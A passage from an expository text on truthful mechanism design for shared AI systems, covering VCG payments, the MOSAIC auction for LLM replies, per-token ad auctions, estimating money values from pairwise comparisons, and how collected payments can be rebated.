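In that 2026 paper, workers give feedback over many rounds, and the platform decides how much weight to give each worker's answers. The goal is a rule that gives honest workers more influence over the whole period than they could get by lying. Such a rule may suit people who label data every week, but a hospital that reports once, before a single training run, has no later rounds to earn influence in.

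## Charging for influence on a single reply

An operator can decide each reply separately instead of training a new model. For every prompt, it collects people's valuations of the possible replies, picks a reply and charges people for their influence on the choice. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for advertising, since companies might pay to have a chatbot mention their products. VCG is hard to use here because it requires the operator to find the best reply. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write more than $10^{450}$ different replies of 100 tokens, so the operator can't check them all.

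### When the operator misses the best option

Suppose the operator for Ana, Ben and Chloe saves time by checking only options that are somebody's favourite. It compares A with C, and C wins by 13 dollars to 10. Ana pays nothing and gets nothing. But if she reports 11 dollars for B instead of 6, B looks like her favourite, so the operator checks B too, and B wins. She pays 4 dollars for something worth 6 to her, so lying leaves her 2 dollars better off.

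The lie also raises the group's total from 13 to 15 dollars. As Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, the two gains match because VCG payments tie each participant's gain to the group's total. Anyone who notices that the operator has missed the best option can therefore gain by lying to correct the mistake.

That requires participants to guess how the search works and what everyone else will report. Nisan and Ronen give the example of an auction that sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. The item is worth 2 million dollars to Alice, 1.7 million to Bob and 1 million to Carol. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays 1 million. Alice therefore wants to bid just below Bob, but then Bob wants to bid just below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item.

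One remedy is to search every option on a fixed list, as Sun and colleagues did in their tests. This keeps VCG truthful even if better options exist outside the list. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) points out that the designer has to draw up the list without knowing the participants' valuations.

Nisan and Ronen propose another remedy, called a second chance. Ana reports honestly but also suggests a different set of reports for the operator to try. The operator runs its search on both sets and keeps whichever result has the higher total according to the original reports. Ana can then point the search towards B without lying about its value.

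### How MOSAIC chooses and charges

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, use a list of sampled replies. Their auction, MOSAIC, has the same goal as Sun and colleagues' training rule: a high total value to the participants, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. It works as follows:

1. A sampling model $g$ writes $M$ candidate replies, $y_1,\dots,y_M$.
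2. Each participant reports a value $\hat v_i(y_j)$ for each candidate.
3. The operator gives each candidate a weight that rises with its total value and corrects for how often the sampling model writes it:

$$w_j=\frac{\pi_0(y_j)}{g(y_j)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \hat v_i(y_j)\Big).$$

4. The operator draws one candidate at random, with probabilities $q_j$ proportional to the weights. This is known as a softmax.
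5. Each participant pays

$$p_i=\sum_j q_j\,\hat v_i(y_j)-\lambda\log\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j^{-i}},$$

where $w_j^{-i}$ is the weight that candidate $j$ would have without participant $i$'s report.

As before, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Step 3 needs the correction because the sampling model may be more likely than the original model to write certain replies. If it is twice as likely to write a particular reply, that reply gets half the weight.

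Suppose the three candidates are a brief, a medium and a long reply, and Ana, Ben and Chloe value them as they valued the three settings. Let $\lambda$ be 5 dollars, and suppose the sampling model is twice as likely as the original to write the long reply.

| | Brief | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Exponential of total ÷ 5 | 7.39 | 20.09 | 13.46 |
| Correction | 1 | 1 | ½ |
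| Weight | 7.39 | 20.09 | 6.73 |
| Probability | 21.6% | 58.7% | 19.7% |

The charges follow from these weights. Amounts are in dollars, rounded to the nearest cent.

| | Average value | Charge | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.68 | 1.14 | 4.55 |
| Ben | 4.51 | 0.75 | 3.76 |
| Chloe | 3.33 | 0.36 | 2.97 |

If Ben reports 100 dollars for the long reply, he will almost certainly get it. But his charge rises to 12.37 dollars for a reply worth 8 dollars to him, so he loses 4.37 dollars instead of gaining 3.76 dollars.

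Soumalias and colleagues derive these charges from Rochet's work on cyclic monotonicity and call them Rochet payments. As in other truthful rules that choose at random, the charge is the average reported value minus a convex function whose slopes are the probabilities. Here that function is $\lambda\log\sum_j w_j$ plus an amount that doesn't depend on the participant's own report.

That added amount affects who wants to take part. Without it, Ana, Ben and Chloe would each net 17.66 dollars, and the operator would have to pay them. A company selling private internet connections could then profit by joining an advertising auction about music lessons. Soumalias and colleagues therefore subtract what a participant would net by reporting zero for every candidate. Someone who values every candidate at zero now neither pays nor gains anything.

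### VCG on a short list

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because nobody can find the best of all possible replies, or the best probability of giving each one. But finding the best probabilities is easy for a list of candidate replies, and there MOSAIC is a form of VCG.

For any set of probabilities $q$ over the candidates, consider the total

$$\sum_j q_j\Big[\sum_i \hat v_i(y_j)+\lambda\log\frac{\pi_0(y_j)}{g(y_j)}\Big]-\lambda\sum_j q_j\log q_j.$$

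The last term rewards entropy, which is zero when one reply is certain and highest when all replies are equally likely. MOSAIC's probabilities maximize this total. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, had already proved the same result for a similar rule from privacy research and gave payments that make that rule truthful. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains these as the VCG payments for a game with an extra player who cares only about entropy.

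The same explanation works for MOSAIC. The total excluding Ana's own value could have reached 13.12 dollars without her, and it is 11.98 dollars with her. Her charge is the difference, 1.14 dollars. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the operator becomes certain to choose the medium reply, and Ana's charge approaches the 4 dollars she pays under ordinary VCG.

MOSAIC is therefore truthful on any given list of candidates, however short. But participants may be able to influence which candidates get onto the list. If Ana could keep the long reply off it, her average net value would rise from 4.55 to 6.80 dollars.

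This matters in practice because MOSAIC performs much better when the sampling model's prompt describes each advertiser. Soumalias and colleagues let advertisers write their own descriptions and compare this to search engine optimization. They say the descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, which would rule out false claims. But an advertiser could still choose the true description that produces the most favourable candidate replies, and the proof of truthfulness doesn't cover that choice.

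### Who can lose money

Ana pays 1.14 dollars whichever reply the operator draws. About one time in five, the operator draws the long reply, which is worth nothing to her, so she loses money. The operator could prevent this by charging her 20 per cent of her reported value for the reply she gets. She would pay 2.00 dollars for the brief reply, 1.20 for the medium one and nothing for the long one. Her average charge would be the same, so honesty would still be best on average.

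That solution fails when participants dislike some of the replies. For example, an airline may lose business if a chatbot recommends its rival. Suppose every candidate is worth −10 dollars to the airline. MOSAIC charges it nothing, because its report doesn't affect the probabilities, but the airline still loses 10 dollars. A fixed rebate of 10 dollars would cover this loss, but not the loss of an airline that valued every candidate at −1,000 dollars. If the rebate depended on the airline's own report, the airline would have a reason to exaggerate its loss.

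Soumalias and colleagues argue that every truthful mechanism with MOSAIC's probabilities has this problem, because its payments can differ from MOSAIC's only by such a fixed amount. If some participants are bound to lose on average, no way of spreading the charges across the draws can keep them from ever losing. MOSAIC does guarantee that people who value every candidate at zero or more don't lose on average.

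As with ordinary VCG, an honest participant does at least as well on average as by saying nothing, provided the list stays the same. Ana would get 4.55 dollars on average if she reports honestly, compared with 3.36 if she says nothing. An advertiser doesn't have this guarantee if staying out would also remove its description from the sampling prompt, because the list would then change.

### How many candidates are enough

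As the operator samples more candidates, MOSAIC's probabilities approach those of the best possible model for that prompt. The typical error shrinks with the square root of $M$, so halving it takes four times as many candidates. The sampling model must also be able to write every reply the original model might give.

In Soumalias and colleagues' general bound on the error, the number of candidates required grows with the square of the number of possible replies. The theory therefore doesn't show that a practical number of candidates will be enough, and the case for a short list rests on their experiments.

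The MOSAIC experiments used Llama-2 7B and 50 user queries, such as how to learn a musical instrument online. Each query had two invented advertisers and was run 25 times, for 1,250 runs in total. Each advertiser's model was Llama-2 with an instruction to advertise that company. An advertiser's value for a reply was the logarithm of how many times likelier its model was to write that reply than Llama-2 was without that instruction.

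Sampling four candidates with descriptions in the prompt produced replies closer to the best model's than sampling 20 without them. With 20 candidates and descriptions, the replies were almost as probable under the best model as replies drawn from that model itself are estimated to be. That estimate is rough because Soumalias and colleagues lacked the resources to train the best model and used the original model's replies as a stand-in. Their sampling method also drops unlikely words, which can break the condition that the sampling model be able to write every reply.

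Without descriptions, the candidates rarely mentioned the advertisers, so the advertisers had little to gain. In the published sample for the music query, only the version with descriptions named the two companies. Including descriptions also produced revenue for the operator and left the advertisers with a gain on average. The correlation between an advertiser's reward and its net gain was 0.8 with the adjustment for participants who value nothing, and 0.4 without it.

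Results were similar with five and ten advertisers, and with another language model, Google's Flan-T5. On a single graphics processor, writing 20 candidate replies took 60.5 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for one ordinary reply. Splitting the work between two processors would cut the time to about 30 seconds.

These experiments show that sampling can work without training a model for every prompt. They are weaker evidence about money, because the values were differences in log-probability, not dollar amounts. They also don't show whether users would accept the replies. Soumalias and colleagues measured a reply's usefulness by how likely the original model was to write it, and replies with advertising still scored worse than ordinary ones.

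### Bidding one token at a time

An earlier paper, *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), proposes an auction for each token instead of sampling whole replies. Each advertiser submits a single bid in money and has its own language model, which gives probabilities for the next token. The operator averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids, draws a token, and repeats the process. In the paper's example, an airline and a resort in Hawaii share an advertisement that invites people to fly with the airline and stay at the resort.

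Suppose the airline's model always picks "fly" as the next word, the resort's always picks "stay", and each company bids 2 dollars, so each word has a 50% chance. If the draw gives "fly", the airline pays the lowest bid that would have produced "fly" with the same random number. If it gives "stay", the airline pays nothing. On average, the airline pays 39 cents. This is a version of Vickrey's second-price auction.

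Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one set of token probabilities to another if every probability in it is closer to the one the advertiser's own model gives and errs in the same direction. They don't need to know how much the advertiser values every possible set. Under this assumption, a higher bid always helps the advertiser if the operator averages the models' probabilities, but it may not if the operator averages their logarithms, another common method. For example, if two advertisers' models both give a token a probability of 1/2 but disagree about the other tokens, averaging logarithms with equal bids can give that token a probability of 5/9.

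The auction also requires the operator to know each advertiser's true model. Otherwise, an advertiser can easily gain by lying. Suppose one advertiser wants a word 60 per cent of the time, its rival wants it 20 per cent of the time, and each bids 1 dollar. The average is 40 per cent. If the first advertiser submits a model that always gives the word, the average rises to the 60 per cent it wants, and it pays about 15 cents. With its honest model, it could bid 39 dollars and still get only 59 per cent, and it would pay 1.09 dollars on average.

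Dütting and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that language models are too opaque for advertisers to benefit from misreporting them. That is plausible for subtle changes to individual probabilities. But Soumalias and colleagues made their advertisers' models just by adding an instruction to the prompt, and a real advertiser could easily write a more insistent one.

Bidding by the token has another drawback, which Soumalias and colleagues call the exposure problem. An airline might pay for most of a sentence recommending cheap flights to Hawaii and then see its rival's name at the end. MOSAIC avoids this because participants value complete replies, but it needs more computing. For a 200-token reply and two advertisers, the token auction runs the advertisers' models 400 times, while MOSAIC with 20 candidates needs 4,060 runs.

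### From advertisers to users

OpenAI already auctions advertising in ChatGPT, but it sells space below the answers, not influence over their wording. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model nominates advertisements that fit the conversation, and an auction sets their placement and price. Separate software writes the answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement. At the end of August 2026, this business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

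OpenAI has come closest to selling text with a format called Sponsored Agents. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the company is testing advertisements that open a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The business may influence what that agent writes, but it doesn't compete with other advertisers over one shared reply. Other companies also place advertisements near AI answers. According to Sostav.ru's *26% ответов ChatGPT содержат рекламу* (2026), advertisements appear for nearly 30 per cent of suitable queries in Google's AI Mode, but that figure doesn't show whether advertisers can influence the wording.

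Advertisers are well suited to auctions because they can estimate what a mention is worth. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT ads recommends starting with a maximum bid of 3 to 5 dollars per click. A company that would pay 4 dollars for a click, and expects one reader in fifty to click, can value a mention at 8 cents. It also has an advertising budget and can check later whether its estimate was right.

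Ana has no comparable figure for a medium-length reply. She would have to put a price on each of 20 candidate replies every time someone used the assistant, which would take longer than reading the answer. A reward model could do this for her, but it would first have to learn her preferences in dollars. Businesses that use an assistant for paid work are closer to advertisers, because a better reply may save them staff time that they can price.

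Random losses also matter more to users than to advertisers. An advertiser in a million auctions can accept a bad draw because its overall results will be close to the average. Someone who asks a shared assistant one important question gets a single draw, and may care more about avoiding a bad reply than about the average. MOSAIC's honesty guarantee assumes that participants don't mind this risk.

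In the advertising version, the user who asks the question has no vote. MOSAIC protects the user only through the penalty for departing from the original model, and the operator decides how heavily that penalty counts. If the operator sets $\lambda$ low to earn more from advertisers, the payments will still make advertisers report their preferences honestly, but the user will get a worse answer.

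## Getting money values from comparisons and imperfect reports

VCG requires a money value for every option, but AI developers usually ask people only which of two replies they prefer. Landolt and colleagues try to derive money values from comparisons in a mechanism that pays households to shift their electricity use. They ask each household to compare options, then use the answers to estimate its costs and set VCG payments. The method depends on an assumption about how comparisons translate into dollars, and that assumption is unlikely to hold for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

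### VCG on estimated costs

Landolt and colleagues describe each option by $d$ numerical features and assume that a household's cost is a weighted sum of them. In their example, the features are the squares of the kilowatt-hours shifted in each room. If the weight for the living room is 0.2, shifting 3 kilowatt-hours there costs the household 0.2 × 9 = 1.80 dollars in discomfort. The operator knows the features but not the weights. It proceeds as follows:

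1. Choose $K$ pairs of options for each household to compare.
2. Ask the household which option in each pair it prefers.
3. Find the weights that make its answers most likely under the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Choose the allocation with the lowest total estimated cost.
5. Pay each household what its participation saves the others, according to their estimated costs.

If every pair differs only in the living room, the operator learns nothing about the bedroom. Landolt and colleagues therefore choose pairs using D-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments. If $x$ is the difference between the features of two options, the method picks the mix of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the average of $xx^{\top}$. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. With $d$ features, it needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, so 15 are enough for five features,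 however many options there are. The operator asks about the same pairs repeatedly to learn how often the household prefers one option to the other.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated cost difference between any two options is at most $\varepsilon_K$, which is of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

if we leave out a logarithmic factor. Four times as many comparisons halve it. The same $\varepsilon_K$ limits how much a household can gain by lying and how much an honest one can lose by taking part. If all $N$ households are honest, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most about $N$ times that amount.

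The proof is the same as for ordinary VCG, but with estimated costs in place of reported ones, so a household can gain only to the extent that the estimate of its own cost is wrong. Sun and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive their limit for noisy reward models.

However, the paper's payment formula needs a correction. To work out what a household saves the others, the operator has to compare the others' costs with what those costs would be if that household did nothing. The published formula instead compares them with the lowest cost the others could bear under any feasible allocation, including one where this household does all the work. The resulting payment can never be positive, so the household would get nothing or owe money. The proof of honesty still holds, because the comparison doesn't depend on the household's own answers, but the proof that honest households don't lose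 much requires the corrected formula.

When the operator has to allocate electricity repeatedly, it can alternate between collecting comparisons and applying VCG. Each stage begins with $K$ comparisons, for which every household gets a fixed payment large enough to cover any cost. In stage $s$, the operator then applies VCG for about $\tfrac{5}{6}K\sqrt{s}$ rounds. With five comparisons per stage, that means 4 rounds in the first stage and 20 in the twenty-fifth. After $T$ rounds, a liar's total gain, an honest household's total loss and the group's total excess cost are all at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. These bounds assume that households' costs stay the same throughout.

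Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that together had to shift 15 kilowatt-hours of heating and cooling. Each household had 15 options and cost weights between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour. One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than they really were. The table shows the most it gained from each lie, in dollars, after 1,000 comparisons. Under the pay-as-bid rule, the operator pays each household its estimated cost.

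| Change in the household's weights | Largest gain, pay-as-bid | Largest gain, VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Exaggerating is profitable under pay-as-bid but gains almost nothing under VCG. However, making 1,000 comparisons at 15 seconds each would take a real household more than four hours, which is a lot to ask when the added accuracy is worth a few cents.

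### Why comparisons don't reveal dollars

People differ in how consistently they choose. The Bradley-Terry model can allow for this with a personal scale $\beta_i$, which makes the probability that person $i$ picks $a$ over $b$

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i[v_i(a)-v_i(b)]}}.$$

The answers show only the product of $\beta_i$ and the difference in value, so a person who cares a lot but answers erratically can look the same as one who cares little and answers carefully. Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows each person's $\beta_i$, and they set it to 1 for everyone. They suggest that people might think longer when necessary to make everyone's answers equally consistent, but admit that this may be difficult in practice.

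Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that offers only brief answers (A) or long ones (C). As before, A is worth 10 dollars more than C to Ana, and C is worth 8 dollars more than A to Ben. Ana answers in a hurry, so her scale is 0.1 per dollar, and Ben's is 0.25 per dollar.

| | True difference | Scale per dollar | Picks favourite | Estimate if the scale is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 dollars for A | 0.1 | 73% | 1 dollar for A |
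| Ben | 8 dollars for C | 0.25 | 88% | 2 dollars for C |

The operator chooses C, although A is worth more to Ana and Ben together. It charges Ben 1 dollar for Ana's loss, which is really 10 dollars.

The mistake also removes the incentive to be honest. If Ana dishonestly picks A 99 times in 100, the operator's estimate for her rises to 4.6 dollars and A wins. She pays 2 dollars for something worth 10 to her. Her lie helps the group in this case, but she would have the same reason to tell it if A were worth only 6 dollars to her, and then the group would lose 2 dollars. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would only make the operator more certain of the wrong amounts.

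Researchers often fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a method for adapting a model to one person, in which the weights on the rewards must add up to 1. This separates the weights from the person's consistency and shows which rewards matter most to that person, but not whether Ana cares more than Ben.

Ordinary AI training collects even less information, since each person may judge a given pair only once. If 60 people in 100 choose a reply, all 100 may slightly prefer it, with some choosing the other by chance, or 40 may hate it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover a population's average utility, and studies how many repeated comparisons would be.

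### Adding prices to the comparisons

In Landolt and colleagues' method, both options in a pair always carry the same payment, so it cancels out. Money therefore doesn't influence the answers, but the operator can't infer the scale from them either. In an appendix, they propose extra questions that offer the same option with two different payments. If Ana's scale is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.25, Ana should choose "A and 5 dollars" over plain "A" 62 per cent of the time, and Ben should choose the equivalent 78 per cent of the time. The operator could work backwards from these percentages to the scales, and then to the true values of 10 and 8 dollars.

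But hardly anyone would turn down 5 free dollars 38 times in 100. Ana may waver between brief and long answers because they are hard to compare, but she can easily tell that 5 dollars is better than nothing. If she took the 5 dollars 99 times in 100, the operator would estimate her scale at 0.92 and conclude that A was worth only about 1.09 dollars more to her than C.

Attaching the money to a choice between different options would be better. The operator could ask Ana whether she prefers A or C plus some money, and vary the amount. She should choose each equally often when the amount is 10 dollars, whatever her scale. Landolt and colleagues say that any pair of options would work in principle, and chose identical ones to simplify the analysis.

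Prices also help when people are very consistent. If everyone's scale were 1 per dollar, Ben would pick A over C about once in 3,000 comparisons, and Ana would pick C over A about once in 22,000. After a thousand comparisons, each would probably have given the same answer every time, and the operator couldn't tell a gap of 8 dollars from a gap of 10. Adding 9 dollars to C would bring Ana's choice close enough to even to make her answers informative. A person who chooses almost at random needs far more questions. The error limit in Landolt and colleagues' appendix is proportional to $1/\beta_i$, so halving the scale quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

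*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports the closest thing to a large trial of priced comparisons. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better reply. Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies are a bad measure of importance even for a single person. Someone may nearly always choose a reply without a spelling mistake over one with a mistake, and a reply without dangerous medical advice over one that contains it. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the two improvements the same weight.

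In one experiment, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the same model as the labeler in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts led to a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for training on choices.

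This is good evidence that people can give useful amounts, but the amounts aren't ready to use in VCG. The labelers never had to pay, so they lost nothing by naming a high figure. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which is reasonable for learning what one developer wants. In a group, it would count someone who would pay up to 10 dollars for a better reply the same as someone who would pay up to 1 dollar. An operator might want that to offset differences in wealth, but its charges would no longer match the dollar losses people cause others.

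### How many people report honestly

Economists have tested the pivotal mechanism, which is VCG with Clarke's payments, on people. In a typical experiment, a group decides whether to carry out a project. The experimenters assign each person a value for the project, so they can see who lies.

The early results were poor. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rule to groups of five or ten people who each knew only their own value. Fewer than 10 per cent of the bids were honest. The researchers hadn't expected so large a failure and did not settle on an explanation.

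Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that people couldn't see why honesty was best. In any one situation, some lies do just as well as the truth, so people have to understand the whole range of situations to see the advantage of honesty. When participants got only an explanation of the rule, 16 per cent of bids were honest, compared with 47 per cent when they also got detailed tables of what they would earn.

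In *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) gave pairs of students the tables without explaining the rule. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. Over 20 rounds, students with the lower value picked a best strategy 74 per cent of the time, and those with the higher value 82 per cent.

These figures overstate honesty, because each student had two equally good numbers to choose from. Students with a value of 9 chose 9 in only 72 of their 400 choices, and chose 8 in 224. Choosing 8 earned them the same amount but reduced their partner's earnings by 10 points. In the other group, only 40 per cent of choices were exactly honest. The pairs still carried out the worthwhile project at least 92 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when students simply offered contributions. A mechanism can therefore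 reach a good decision even when most reports are not exactly honest, as long as the lies are small and the choice is simple.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct larger lies. If both students reported zero, the project wouldn't go ahead, and neither could gain by changing their report alone, because that student would have to pay the full 20 to get the project. *Secure Implementation Experiments* discusses this weakness of truthful mechanisms, which often have other equilibria in which people don't report honestly. According to Homma and colleagues, the paper found that people chose their best strategy significantly more often in a Groves mechanism without such equilibria than in the pivotal mechanism.

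Tables are a promising aid for a shared AI system, but they grow quickly. Students in Homma and colleagues' study chose whole numbers from 0 to 20, so each table had 441 cells for two people and one decision. Comparisons avoid the table by asking people simple questions without showing them the payment rule. That makes it easier to answer honestly, but people who don't know how the operator will use their answers may still exaggerate their preferences.

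### Checking answers against the truth

Sometimes a platform can reward honesty without charging anyone, because it can find out later who was right. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan consider drivers who judge which of two AI-written traffic reports is correct. The platform averages the drivers' stated probabilities, uses the result to fine-tune the model, and later checks what happened. In California, for example, nearly 40,000 sensors in the road record traffic, but outside platforms get the data only after a delay. The platform then adjusts each driver's weight in the average based on how accurate their answers were.

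Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is best for drivers who want long-term influence. Over $T$ rounds, the platform's total shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The same order holds even if only one driver answers each round. The median's shortfall can instead grow in proportion to $T$, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate driver.

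The scale problem doesn't arise either, since everyone states a probability for the same event. But the method needs a fact to check each report against, such as a road sensor's reading for a driver's estimate of congestion. No fact could show that Ana is wrong to prefer brief answers.

### Letting an AI agent report

People who struggle with the payment rule could have an AI agent report for them. The agent would learn what its user likes and then submit a value for every option, including all 20 candidate replies, which would take Ana too long to price herself.

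Current agents don't reliably treat honesty as the best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item and found that truthfulness depended on the model. How an operator presents the mechanism also matters. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests whether changes that economists designed to help human participants, such as simpler formats and guided reasoning, also help language models. It scores an agent's stated plan separately from its decisions, since a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares models with people across auction formats and finds that the formats rank in the same order for both.

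However, a user's agent doesn't have to think strategically. Since VCG makes honesty the best strategy, a developer can program the agent to submit its best estimate of the user's values. Errors in that estimate can still hurt the user, but as with a noisy reward model, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ dollars on every option costs the user at most $2\varepsilon$. In the original example with three colleagues, suppose Ana's agent thinks A is worth 16 dollars to her instead of 10. A then wins, and Ana loses 3 dollars, just as if she had exaggerated on purpose.

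An agent that learns from comparisons also has the scale problem. It may learn that Ana prefers A to C without learning whether the difference is worth 1 dollar or 10. The agent saves her from filling in the form every time, but somebody still has to ask her a few questions about money.

### When the prompt changes the preferences

A language model may prefer one option under one prompt and a different option under another. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that VCG fails for such agents. According to the thesis, whatever the payments, some assignment of prompts will stop honesty from being the best strategy for at least one agent.

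In the proof, an agent's prompt makes it prefer option $a$ to option $a'$, but the agent reports as if another prompt had made it prefer $a'$. According to the proof, the agent can gain from this lie. But the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so agents pay less the more they harm others. Under the reversed rule, Ana would receive 13 dollars for getting A instead of paying 13. She could report 200 for A and end up with 23 dollars, compared with 10 if she reported honestly. This gain doesn't depend on prompts, so the same argument would wrongly imply that VCG fails for people too.

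With the correct sign, the agent never gains by lying. Once the prompt is fixed, the agent has an ordinary valuation, and the usual proof of honesty applies.

The changing preferences are still a problem, but the fault is in the report, not the payment. Suppose Ana's agent normally reports her true values of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, but a prompt telling it to be thorough makes it report 0, 6 and 10. C then wins with a total reported value of 23, and Ana pays nothing for an option that is worth nothing to her. VCG picked the best option for the values it received. A vote or a median would also go wrong if the agent supplied the wrong favourite.

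Guo recommends "obviously" strategy-proof mechanisms, in which the worst result of being honest at each step is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Such mechanisms may well help agents that reason badly. Guo estimates that for GPT-4, now an old model, poor choices within a two-step horizon account for 0.138 of a total violation rate of 0.157, and prompts that reverse a preference account for only 0.019. But Guo's upper bound on the prompt effect grows with the number of decisions the agent makes, so a changing prompt has more chances to cause errors in a mechanism with many simple steps than in one with a single sealed report.

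To judge whether an agent's report is honest, we first have to decide whose valuation it should express. If the agent acts for Ana, its report should express what she wants, but whoever writes the agent's prompt can influence that report. An operator that writes the prompt could steer Ana's influence on the outcome without tampering with the payments. Ana could ask her agent to value the same options under several differently worded prompts and check whether the values differ. If it values A at 10 dollars under one wording and 0 under another, she has to decide which is right, because the payment rule can't be used to determine that.

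## Where the collected money goes

The VCG mechanism picks option B, the best setting for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but they end up worse off as a group than if the operator had installed option C without asking anyone. Option B is worth 15 dollars to them, 2 more than option C. Keeping everyone honest requires a 4-dollar payment from Ana, which leaves the group with 11 dollars instead of the 13 they would have had with option C.

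The company that provides the assistant could keep the money Ana pays as income. But the three colleagues would rather have it back, and the obvious ways of returning it give them a reason to lie about their preferences again.

### Why the group can't share it out

Suppose the operator splits the 4 dollars equally, and each person gets back 1.33. Ben now gains when Ana's bill rises. He could already raise it to 5 dollars by reporting 9 dollars for C instead of 8, but now that lie earns him an extra 33 cents. If he also reports 4 dollars for A, it looks as if A would have won without Chloe, so Chloe owes 3 dollars. The operator then collects 8 dollars, and Ben's share doubles to 2.67.

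These lies can also lead the system to choose the wrong option. Chloe, acting alone, would gain by reporting 6.50 dollars for C instead of 5. If she does so while Ben reports 9, C's total rises to 15.50 dollars and C beats B.

A rebate therefore preserves the incentive to report honestly only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* derives this from two older results. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that when people may hold any valuations, the only truthful mechanisms that always pick the option with the highest total value are those of the Groves form. In 1979 Bengt Holmström extended the result to restricted valuations, as long as any valuation a person might have can change smoothly into any other. Any rebate must then be part of $h_i$, the amount in a Groves payment that the operator can choose freely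 as long as it depends only on the other people's reports.

Green and Laffont also showed in a 1979 book that no choice of these amounts makes the payments add up to zero in general. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose the assistant has an optional feature that each of the three colleagues either values at 10 dollars or would pay 6 dollars to avoid. The operator should switch it on if at least two of them want it, because the total value is then positive.

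Let $a$ be what the operator pays a person when neither of their two colleagues wants the feature, and $c$ what it pays when both do. When exactly one colleague wants it, the person's answer decides the outcome. A yes is worth a net 10 − 6 = 4 dollars to the two colleagues, so a Groves mechanism must pay the person $b+4$ for a yes and $b$ for a no, for some amount $b$.

| How many want the feature | What the operator pays out in total |
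|---|---|
| None | $3a$ |
| One | $a+2b$ |
| Two | $2(b+4)+c$ |
| Three | $3c$ |

The first, second and last rows are zero only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, but then the operator has to pay 8 dollars when two people want the feature. Clarke's version removes that deficit by setting $b$ to −4. But when only one person wants the feature, the other two then pay 4 dollars each to keep it off, and the operator keeps the 8 dollars. Treating the three people differently doesn't help, because averaging a balanced rule of that kind over every way of swapping their roles would produce a balanced rule that treats them alike, which is impossible.

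Exact balance is possible in some special settings, including certain auctions of several objects that *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) identifies. However, a shared decision about how an assistant behaves is closer to the public projects that Green and Laffont studied.

### Rebates based on what the others report

Cavallo's rebate gives each of $n$ people

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\min_{v_i}\;R(v_i,\hat v_{-i}),$$

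where $R$ is the total that VCG would collect. The operator works out the smallest total that any report from person $i$ could have produced, given what the others reported, and pays that person one $n$th of it. Nobody can influence their own rebate. The rebates also can't add up to more than the operator has collected, since each is at most one $n$th of the true total.

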